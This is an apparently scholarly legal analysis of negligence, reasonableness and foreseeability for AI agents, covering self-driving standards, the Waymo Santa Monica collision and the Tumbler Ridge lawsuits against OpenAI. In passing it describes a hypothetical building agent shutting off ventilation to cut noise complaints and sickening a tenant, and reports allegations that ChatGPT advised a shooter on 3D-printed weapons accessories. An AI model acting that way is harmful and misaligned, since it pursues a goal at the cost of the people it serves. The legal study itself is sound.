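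In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), participants' judgments of reasonableness consistently depended on how other people behaved and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. This fits poorly with the Hand formula, which makes cost central. After reviewing the research, Tobia (2026) concludes in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that the ordinary idea of reasonableness is an intermediate standard that mixes what people do with what they should do, rather than a cost-benefit calculation or a demanding moral ideal. This idea may not be limited to Americans. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Nature of Reasonableness* that the concept has a common core across languages and legal systems.

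Survey answers may not predict how juries would judge AI agents, because jurors hear evidence and instructions and then deliberate, and none of Tobia's thirteen quantities involved AI agents. But if Jaeger's finding carries over, the tenant's lawyer should not rely on showing that a £100 visit would have removed a £2,000 risk, because evidence that other landlords' systems catch such messages might persuade a jury more. The standard would then stay low while most landlords had poor agents and rise as good ones spread.

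### Whether AI models judge as people do

An agent that manages flats makes many small judgments of reasonableness itself, such as how long to wait before chasing a contractor. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested whether AI models make such judgments the way people do. They used Tobia's thirteen questions and added twelve. For each question, they asked about half of their 500 participants for the reasonable amount and the others for the ideal amount. They then asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount, twenty times per question.

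They concluded that the models broadly track human judgment. On most questions the two sets of answers overlapped heavily, although on 23 of the 25 the difference between them was statistically significant. Some of the gaps between the medians, the middle answers, were large:

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
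| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that no median was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to accept when one median is nine times the other. They also noticed that these gaps tend to favor governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for that. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

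The models also agreed with one another much more than people did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, the models almost always answered 24 hours. The researchers interpret this as turning a standard into a rule. If thousands of landlords used agents built on the same few models, a poor answer could become common practice. Based on Jaeger's evidence, jurors might then come to see it as reasonable.

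The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025, told them to answer without reasoning, and gave them no facts about a particular case. Current models given a full case file may do better. The safety spending result is still a reason not to let an agent decide for itself how much care is enough.

### Reasonableness as a goal for AI research

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposed that researchers build the legal standard into AI systems from the start. Rane argued that intelligence and reasonableness are separate qualities and that researchers measured only intelligence, counting a model's mistakes but seldom asking what kind they were or whether a person could understand and work around them. Rane used *Vaughan* to argue that a model's known tendency to behave erratically should not excuse the harm it causes.

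The proposal had limits, several of which Rane pointed out. Nobody wants a program that predicts the shapes of proteins to confine itself to ideas a reasonable person would have. Reasonableness also varies from place to place. A system built in the United States to spot poachers in drone footage of African parks might mistake a farmer protecting his livestock for a poacher. Rane also did not think anyone could reduce the standard to a few numbers, which makes it hard to use in training because developers need some way to score each answer.

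A model that learned to behave like an ordinary careful manager might learn that it is acceptable to forget a fourteen-month-old message, even though section 289 would require a person with the agent's superior memory to use that message. Rane partly anticipated this problem by calling the human standard "only a *lower* bound" for algorithms that police use.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposed that judges ask language models what ordinary people consider reasonable, because surveys are slow and expensive. Judges could check their intuitions against the answers, and people who could not afford a mock jury could try out their arguments on a simulated one. Arbel hopes that models, used with care, might become "a dictionary for reasonableness judgments". But the findings of Patel and colleagues suggest that a judge who asked the models about a landlord's notice would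 get the answer "24 hours" almost every time and would not learn that people disagree.

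## Emergencies, reaction time and the careful driver

The building agent had fourteen months to act on the yellow flame. Many accidents leave a person only a second or two to react, and courts expect less of someone who has no time to think. An AI agent that decides in milliseconds seems to hardly need that allowance. Self-driving cars are the best test of this, because lawmakers have already had to decide what kind of human driver they should match.

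### The uplifted knife

American lawyers call the allowance the sudden emergency doctrine. Under section 9 of the Restatement (Third), a court takes "an unexpected emergency requiring rapid response" into account when it decides whether someone acted as a reasonably careful person. The standard of care stays the same, but careful people who must act at once sometimes choose badly, and a court should not compare their choice with the one they would have made after an hour's thought.

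*Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941) shows how far the allowance for emergencies can go. An armed robber jumped into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to drive. The driver braked and leaped out while the cab was still moving. The cab ran onto the sidewalk and injured a mother and her two children. The court found no negligence, because the driver had feared for his life and had no chance to deliberate.

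Holmes, by then a Supreme Court justice, gave the classic reason in a criminal case, *Brown v. United States* (1921). Brown was supervising digging work for a post office in Texas when a man who had twice attacked him with a knife came at him again. Brown went to his coat, took out a pistol and killed him. The trial judge told the jury that Brown should have retreated if he safely could. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed. "Detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife," Holmes wrote. Brown did not have to stop and consider whether a reasonable man might have escaped.

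The doctrine does not help people who caused the emergency themselves. A driver who was going too fast cannot use the lack of time to brake as an excuse. The doctrine also does not fully excuse people who should have seen the emergency coming. In an example from Prosser's textbook, a driver who sees a child on the curb may have to be ready for the child to dash into the street.

Some courts doubt that emergencies need their own doctrine. In *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), a case about a crash on an icy road, the Colorado Supreme Court told trial judges to stop giving juries a separate instruction on emergencies. The court reasoned that the ordinary instruction on reasonable care already covered them, and that a separate one might lead jurors to apply a lower standard.

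### What remains of the excuse

Fear had a lot to do with the taxi driver's leap, and a deployer could hardly plead that its software panicked. Slow thinking is easier to measure. The distance a car needs to stop is

v × t + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes take hold, and a is the rate of braking. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of replies to a British government call for evidence, includes the claim that courts accept 1.6 seconds as a reasonable reaction time for human drivers. Suppose a self-driving car needs 0.2 seconds, and that both cars brake at 7 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

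| Speed | Human driver stops in | Self-driving car stops in |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 16.3 meters | 5.6 meters |
| 25 mph | 26.8 meters | 11.2 meters |

If a child steps out 10 meters ahead of a car doing 17 mph, a human driver will hit her before touching the brake. A self-driving car will stop with more than four meters to spare, so for that car there was no emergency. If she steps out 4 meters ahead, neither can stop in time. The emergency excuse therefore covers fewer cases for self-driving cars than for human drivers. The remaining cases are mostly a matter of physics, and a deployer needs no special doctrine to argue that no driver, human or machine, could have stopped.

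Holmes did not demand detached reflection of Brown, who was already being attacked with a knife. But a court can reasonably demand it of the engineers who decide how a self-driving car responds to a running child, because they make that decision months earlier and can simulate the scene thousands of times.

Developers cannot anticipate every situation. The Cruise car that dragged a trapped pedestrian was following its routine of pulling over after a collision, which did not fit what had happened. Some respondents to the British call for evidence warned that automated vehicles may not recognize when they have misunderstood a situation, and that people react better to new situations. An unfamiliar situation may therefore be the closest thing to an emergency for an AI agent, even when it has plenty of time to respond. Section 9 makes no allowance for this because it covers only emergencies that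 require a rapid response. Developers can prepare a cautious default for unfamiliar situations, such as stopping and calling a person, but a cautious default can also cause harm, as it did when Cruise's car pulled over.

The same applies away from the road. Suppose a tenant's carbon monoxide alarm sounds at 3 a.m. and she messages the property company. A human manager who has just woken might tell her to open a window but forget to tell her to leave the flat, and a court would probably make some allowance for that. An AI agent does not have to wake up, and its deployer could have written the correct reply months before. But the agent cannot see the flat either, and if the tenant writes only that "the thing in the hall is beeping", it may have as little information as the manager.

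### The driver that British law chose

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must be satisfied that a car can drive itself "safely and legally" before it may do so on British roads with nobody monitoring it. The minister must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. Under the Act, the principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

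The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had considered three possible standards in the review that led to the Act:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through his or her own fault;
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

A standard based on the average driver includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a machine has an advantage just by being neither. Comparing overall safety would also allow a car that was unusually safe on highways to be more dangerous than human drivers outside schools. The standard of never causing an accident through fault is much stricter, because even careful drivers occasionally make blameworthy mistakes. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions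 left the choice to ministers.

On June 17, 2026, the Department for Transport opened a consultation on a draft statement. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lower of the two levels the Act mentions, and describes this as a minimum. Under its ten principles, an automated vehicle should obey traffic law, keep control, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision. It should also do more than brake fast, because it should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively".

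The principles leave much room for judgment. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version for automated lane-keeping systems. It would define the careful and competent driver as a person good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners, which is a human standard well above the ordinary level.

A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses a similar phrase, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The regulation had not yet been adopted when the department published its consultation, but the department expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Parliament must still approve the British principles, and the department expects the wider rules for self-driving vehicles to be in place in the second half of 2027.

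### The case for a higher standard

Many of the 80 people and organizations that answered the department's call for evidence in 2025 commented on how high the standard should be. Some thought "careful and competent" was too low for machines that don't get tired or distracted by phones, and said it implied accepting the current number of deaths and serious injuries. Some wanted vehicles to beat the 1.6-second reaction time. Others thought the standard was about right, or wanted ministers to treat it as a starting point and reassess it as the technology improved.

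The department gave several reasons for rejecting a higher standard. A careful driver is better than the average one, so matching the careful driver should reduce casualties. Nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. A higher British standard could also require more of manufacturers than the UN regulation does, which would delay self-driving cars and the safety benefits the department expects from them.

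The argument about definitions is weak. The department also found that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged from the replies, but it built one by listing behaviors. It could do the same for a higher standard, and reaction time is easier to measure than most of the behaviors it listed.

The better reason against a higher standard is that it could delay safer cars. Some human drivers are drunk or texting, so each year spent waiting for cars that drive as well as a careful person would mean more injuries. But a higher standard would delay only the cars that could not meet it. If the leading cars already drive better than careful people, only their weaker competitors would be delayed, and the number of additional injuries would depend on how many rides those competitors would have provided.

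One respondent feared the opposite risk, that very cautious cars would provoke human drivers to drive aggressively. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it is a reason to define a higher standard by earlier detection and faster braking instead of slower driving everywhere.

Both sides can find some support in public opinion. The department commissioned six workshops in three places and found moderate support for "careful and competent". Support was stronger when participants understood that such a driver is better than average. Participants also found the phrase ambiguous, and one participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, which others liked. A separate survey report by the research group DG Cities found that a standard above the careful human driver could significantly increase public support for the vehicles. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents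 favored the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it.

The department rejected a numerical target, partly because Britain has too few self-driving cars to supply the data. The largest body of data comes from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American areas through June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 actual crashes compared with about 58 expected. Waymo (2026) also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

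The gap is too large to put down to luck, although Waymo did the counting itself. It still would not settle whether the cars meet the British test. Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, while the tenth draft principle calls for comparisons with sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places. Excluding bad driving from the benchmark would lower the expected number of crashes, perhaps by a lot. An average also cannot show whether a car was careful on a particular street.

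### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving away from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, where it had just dropped off a passenger. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign by the school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved forward and ran across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the curb with minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) and is based partly on video from the car and the school. The NTSB investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

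According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph hits with more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph.

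The difference in time behind those numbers is small. At the assumed braking rate of 7 meters per second squared:

1. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 meters.
2. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 meters.
3. Both drivers reach the girl at the same point on the road, so the Waymo car must have started braking 2.3 meters sooner.
4. At 17 mph, a car covers 2.3 meters in 0.3 seconds.

With gentler braking of 5 meters per second squared, the gap would be about 0.4 seconds, and with very hard braking of 9, it would be just over 0.2. In each case, Waymo set a demanding human benchmark, since a driver who took the full 1.6 seconds would probably not have braked before the impact. But Waymo does not give the human reaction time it assumed, so readers cannot check the 14 mph figure from its post alone.

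If the figure is right, then once the girl appeared, the car did better than an attentive person would have, and a court applying the emergency doctrine would probably have excused that person.

### Whether 17 mph was slow enough

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on January 28 that included the seconds before the girl appeared. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It also expected to look at how the system was meant to behave around schools, including its speed, and at what the car did after the impact. Waymo later had to respond to detailed questions from the agency, including how its cars recognize school zones and detect children and groups of children.

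Waymo's comparison leaves this question out. It tests only how fast an attentive human would have braked in "this same situation", which seems to mean already traveling at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw a line of cars outside a school might have expected a door to open and a child to run out, and slowed down beforehand. Prosser's point about the child on the curb applies here, as does the British draft's principle about predicting hazards.

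A small reduction in speed might have been enough. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so a car that began braking at the same place and at the same rate would have stopped before reaching the girl if its starting speed had been no more than

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

This result does not depend on the assumed braking rate of 7 meters per second squared, because the rate cancels out. It does assume that the girl would have been in the same place, which is uncertain because a slower car would have reached her at a different moment. Still, approaching little more than 1 mph slower could have helped as much as reacting considerably faster.

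The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo can fairly say that its car was 8 mph below the limit. American courts usually treat obeying a speed limit as evidence of care but not proof of it, because a limit cannot account for every hazard on the street. A child getting out of a car would be no more careful on one side of the zone boundary than on the other, and a driver who had been doing 15 mph two seconds earlier had little reason to speed up beside the same line of vehicles. But that judgment is easier to make knowing that a child ran out. Many cars pass schools at 17 mph without hitting anyone, and the finding that 15.9 mph would have been slow enough depends on exactly where this girl appeared.

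Fast reactions make the choice of speed harder to judge. A developer can keep the car at the speed a careful person would choose and have it stop sooner, or let it drive faster and stop in the same distance. On the assumptions in the table, a self-driving car at 25 mph needs no more room to stop than a human driver at 12.5 mph. But if a child steps out 4 meters ahead, the human hits her at 12.5 mph and the self-driving car at about 22. A test that requires only a stopping distance "equivalent" to a person's would miss this difference in impact speed. The superior-ability rule would count against the faster car, since it requires an actor with better reactions to make reasonable use of them.

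Investigators have not yet established whether 17 mph was too fast. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. On November 9, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision without reporting a result. In October, NHTSA (2026) also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones.

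The November report was mainly about a different problem, in which reaction time played little part. Waymo's cars had been slowing or stopping for school buses with flashing red lights and then driving past them. In Austin, Texas, where the school district recorded 19 violations, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix on all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, but according to NHTSA most of the incidents happened after that. The agency is now examining whether the fix was adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. No emergency doctrine would help Waymo here, because the cars had detected the buses and had time to wait, as any careful driver would have.

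## Foreseeable harm when the agent predicts better than people

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated something of its kind. A driver passing a school, for example, can foresee that a child might run into the road, even without knowing that one is about to. Judges use this idea to limit what careless people must pay for, and they developed it for people, whose foresight is limited. An agent that estimates the probability of a leak for each boiler in a building can predict more than a person can. A separate problem is that the people who build such agents often cannot predict what the agents will do.

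### Where foreseeability comes in

American courts can consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*:

| Stage | The question | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Could conduct like this foreseeably hurt someone like the claimant? | Judge |
| Breach | How likely and how serious was the foreseeable harm, and what would it have cost to prevent? | Jury |
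| Proximate cause | Was the injury of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk? | Jury |

Proximate cause is the American name for the limit on liability for remote consequences. English lawyers call it remoteness. In England, a judge normally decides all three questions.

The most famous case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railroad guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his package, which contained fireworks. The package exploded, and scales farther along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else and that foreseeability should matter only when a jury decides how far liability extends.

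Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, but courts in most American states still do. The choice matters because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury hears it.

At the breach stage, nobody has to foresee the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk.

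A very small risk can also require action. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, a ship's crew let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. Furnace oil is hard to ignite on water, so the ship's engineer could have foreseen a fire only as a slim possibility. In 1966 the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held the ship's operators liable. It said that a reasonable person may ignore a small risk for a good reason, but that stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

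Better prediction makes the most difference at the breach stage, because the property company already owes its tenants a duty of care and poisoning is the kind of harm a faulty boiler causes. Prediction could also extend liability to more unusual consequences. If fumes made a tenant faint while cooking and a fire started and spread next door, the company might argue that the neighbor's loss was too remote. That argument would be harder to make if its agent had predicted this chain of events a week earlier.

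### One boiler, two probabilities

Suppose the 400 flats are in an American city, where a boiler inspection costs $150 and a court would value a serious poisoning at $2,000,000. A human manager who has forgotten the yellow flame would use the base rate, the average risk for all boilers, which is 1 in 50,000 a year. The expected loss is

$2,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $40

and under the Hand formula no inspection is due. The agent puts the risk for this boiler at 1 in 500. The expected loss is then

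$2,000,000 ÷ 500 = $4,000

and the company should send an inspector. The dividing line is a risk of about 1 in 13,300, assuming that an inspection always finds the fault. If inspections find only half of all faults, the line moves to about 1 in 6,700, and the agent's estimate is still well above it.

Both probabilities can be correct, because the base rate describes boilers in general and the agent's estimate describes a boiler with a reported yellow flame. The manager has less information than the agent, and the court has to decide which information the company should have used. According to Abungu, courts consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The superior-ability rule also favors using the agent's estimate, if the law treats the company as having the agent's information.

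A recorded forecast can help the company too. Jurors who know that a boiler leaked tend to think the leak was more predictable than it was. If the agent had estimated the risk of a $2 million loss at 1 in 200,000, the company could show them that the expected loss had been only $10. A human manager would rarely have such a record.

### Thousands of small risks

An agent can score every hazard in every flat, including boilers, wiring, loose stair rails and blocked vents. If each of 400 flats has 20 hazards, that makes 8,000. Suppose each hazard has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a $2,000,000 injury this year. The expected loss from each is $100, so a $150 inspection costs more than the loss it could be expected to prevent. Yet across the building, the company should expect a serious injury every two and a half years on average.

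The company could therefore foresee that somebody would probably get hurt before long, even though each separate omission was excusable under the formula. The answer is to consider precautions that deal with many risks at once. If an inspector can check all 20 hazards in a flat in one $300 visit, that cost should be compared with a total expected loss of 20 × $100, or $2,000, so the visit is well worth making. An injured tenant's lawyer chooses which missing precaution to complain about, and would choose the inspection.

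Long lists of scores also create a problem of proof. After an accident, the plaintiff's lawyer can pick out the score for that accident, and it will look like a specific warning. To judge it fairly, jurors would have to hear about the other 7,999 scores.

Under *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, even very low risk scores can matter if a precaution is free. An agent can send a tenant a warning for almost nothing, but a tenant who gets twenty a month will probably stop reading them and may miss the one about gas. A court that counts only the cost of sending a message would underestimate the burden of warning people about everything.

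### When the probabilities are wrong

An exaggerated risk score for one boiler wastes at most $150 on an unnecessary inspection, but exaggerated scores for the whole building can waste far more. If the agent rates all 400 boilers at 1 in 500 and the true risk is 1 in 50,000, inspecting them all costs $60,000 and prevents at most $16,000 in expected losses. A company may reasonably discount scores it knows are inflated, but it needs evidence of the inflation, probably from the developer's pooled records.

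If the agent underestimates the risk, the tenant bears the danger. Suppose it rates the boiler at 1 in 50,000 when the true risk is 1 in 500. The company sees an expected loss of $40 and sends nobody. The tenant's lawyer can argue that the company was careless to trust an agent whose calibration nobody had checked. More simply, the lawyer can argue that a competent manager who read about a yellow flame would have sent an inspector without calculating anything, and that a low score should not excuse ignoring such an obvious warning.

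High risk scores from an agent can create liability and low ones may help avoid it, so a company has a reason to prefer an agent that underestimates risks, or to switch off the scoring. Ramakrishnan describes a similar incentive for AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that tests its models for dangers creates evidence that it knew about them. That evidence can lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

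Switching off the forecasts may not work as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could likewise hold a landlord liable for turning off a cheap and reliable forecaster. The landlord's best reply would be that nobody had shown the boiler forecasts to be reliable.

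### Failing to foresee the agent

The boiler agent predicts a harm that its developer and deployer could not have predicted. People often confuse this problem with another, in which the agent does something harmful that the developer and deployer did not expect. Suppose the company tells the building agent to reduce complaints about noise, and the agent turns off the ventilation fans at night. Fumes build up and a tenant falls ill. Even an agent that is excellent at predicting leaks could do this.

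If an agent predicted a harm and its foresight counts as the company's, it is easy to show that someone in the company's position could have foreseen the harm. But if the harm came from the agent behaving unexpectedly, the developer can say that nobody foresaw it.

Abungu argues that developers should not be able to end a case early by saying the harm was unforeseeable. The article concerns physical injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight. In one example, a hospital's agent mistakenly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer would say that the mistake came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated.

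Abungu's answer depends on abstraction, the engineering practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. An engineer who designs a coffee machine this way specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. The argument about AI has four steps:

1. Developers use large neural networks because they are more accurate than simpler models, such as decision trees, whose reasoning people can follow.
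2. Developers often train the networks by reinforcement learning. They specify a reward and let the model find ways to earn it, so they cannot say how it will handle every situation.
3. An agent's opacity and independence therefore come from "abstraction choices", meaning decisions about what to specify and what to leave out.
4. Developers who made these choices for the sake of performance should not escape liability because the result is unpredictable.

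The third step overstates how much choice developers have. Nobody knows how to build a capable general agent from decision trees, so a developer who rejects unpredictable designs may have no practical way to build one. Abungu partly accepts this, writing that the choices are "the reason the technology functions as it does". Developers also fund interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside their models. Abungu replies that developers treat this research as less important than performance, and that a design is not careful just because it is widely used.

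If a developer releases an agent knowing that it sometimes behaves unexpectedly, the developer can foresee that the agent will sometimes hurt someone, even if nobody can foresee how. This rebuts a claim that the harm was wholly unforeseeable, but it does not show that the developer was careless to release the agent.

### Proposals for the courts

Abungu's proposal has three parts:

- Courts would keep the existing law where it already helps injured people. In Oregon, for example, they effectively presume at the duty stage that the harm was foreseeable.
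- Where judges now examine the facts closely before finding a duty, they would use a broad category instead. They would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it came from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people intended.
- Juries would still examine the particular facts when they decided breach and proximate cause.

New York law would change the most, because its courts look closely at the facts of each case when deciding whether a duty exists. The heart patient's family could lose there before reaching a jury. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but allow policy reasons to defeat it, Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. In all these states, the developer could still win by showing that it had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care.

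The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that liability for unforeseeable harm does not make people more careful, because they cannot guard against harm they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that developers could take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. Abungu also responds to the worry that the change would discourage innovation, arguing that it would cover only a small subset of AI uses. That subset will grow as agents take over more work that can injure people.

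In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch also favors "targeted refinements" over new liability law. In Abungu's summary of this position, a developer or user can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil has similarly argued that, for proximate cause, it should be enough that the developer could have anticipated the general risk.

Weil doubts that negligence is enough for the most advanced AI and prefers strict liability. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that some failures come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. If no reasonable precaution existed, a court cannot say that the developer should have taken one.

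Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have decided not to release the model. Courts have long been able to treat going ahead with a dangerous activity as careless in itself. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if a club cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the same idea to drug companies that sell a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

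Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. So the defense that worries Abungu may be rare in practice, perhaps because companies do not want to tell a jury that they cannot predict how their own products will behave.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to help injured people who cannot find out what went wrong inside a model. If a model does something much like a serious human wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. A judge might go further and make the developer prove that it had taken care. The tenant made ill by the missing ventilation could benefit from this rule, because an agent that manages flats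 should not shut off the air to them.

Abungu's category would make misuse foreseeable in every injury case against a developer. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, sometimes by finding no duty, because developers afraid of being sued might withhold abilities that mostly do good. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers, but it can also help people fix those weaknesses. This is a good reason for judges to consider more than foreseeability in misuse cases. It is a much weaker reason when an agent malfunctions, since nobody gains when an agent wrongly moves a heart patient down a surgery list.

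### Whether foresight creates a duty to warn

Foreseeing a harm does not usually create a duty to prevent it. Under American and English law, a swimmer who watches a stranger drown generally has no duty to help, even if the rescue would have been easy. French and German criminal law does punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could do so safely. If Google DeepMind had kept its forecast of Hurricane Isaias to itself, it would probably not have been liable under American law to the people in the storm's path.

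The main exceptions cover people who helped create the danger and people who have a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person. Landlords have such a relationship with their tenants, so the property company cannot disclaim responsibility for the boiler. Its responsibility is less clear if the agent predicts from a tenant's messages that he will attack a former partner who lives elsewhere.

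The leading case on that kind of danger is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Psychiatrists had told the court that they could not predict violence reliably. The majority accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, but considered saving lives more important.

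Justice Stanley Mosk wanted a narrower duty, limited to therapists who had actually predicted violence. He doubted that the profession had any real standard for predicting it. An agent that has recorded a high probability of violence has clearly made the prediction. A well-tested forecaster might supply the standard that Mosk thought was missing, although good results on hurricanes or news questions are weak evidence that an agent can predict violence by a particular person.

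The California court later limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood and did so soon after the county released him. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood because he had not threatened an identifiable person.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Lawsuits against OpenAI are testing how far *Tarasoff* extends. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, it said it had not found "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second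 account, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). On February 10, 2026, she shot dead eight people, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself.

Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI in California. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the main arguments. The claimants say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users.

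On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases. It denied that it had a duty to warn the police and pointed out that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. Some of the suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

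The point about licenses is a fair reading of *Tarasoff*, but a court could still extend the duty to a new relationship. OpenAI could read the conversations and close the account, so it was more than a bystander. Still, it had much less influence over Van Rootselaar than a hospital has over a patient. *Thompson* could also defeat the claim if she had not threatened a specific person. The public cannot yet judge whether she did, because OpenAI wants the chat records kept sealed.

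According to the claimants, the software found worrying messages and people recognized the danger, so the lawsuits do not depend on superhuman foresight. They are closer to Mosk's narrow duty than to a general duty to predict violence.

The families would not have to establish a duty to rescue if they could show that ChatGPT helped create the danger. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that the chatbot advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories. If that is true, the families could base a claim on the chatbot's advice instead of the company's silence, but they would still have to prove breach and causation.

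OpenAI has since revised its criteria and says it would now refer the same account to the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. This suggests that a lower threshold was workable, but it does not prove that the old one was careless. American courts generally do not let claimants use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence.

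### Privacy and false alarms

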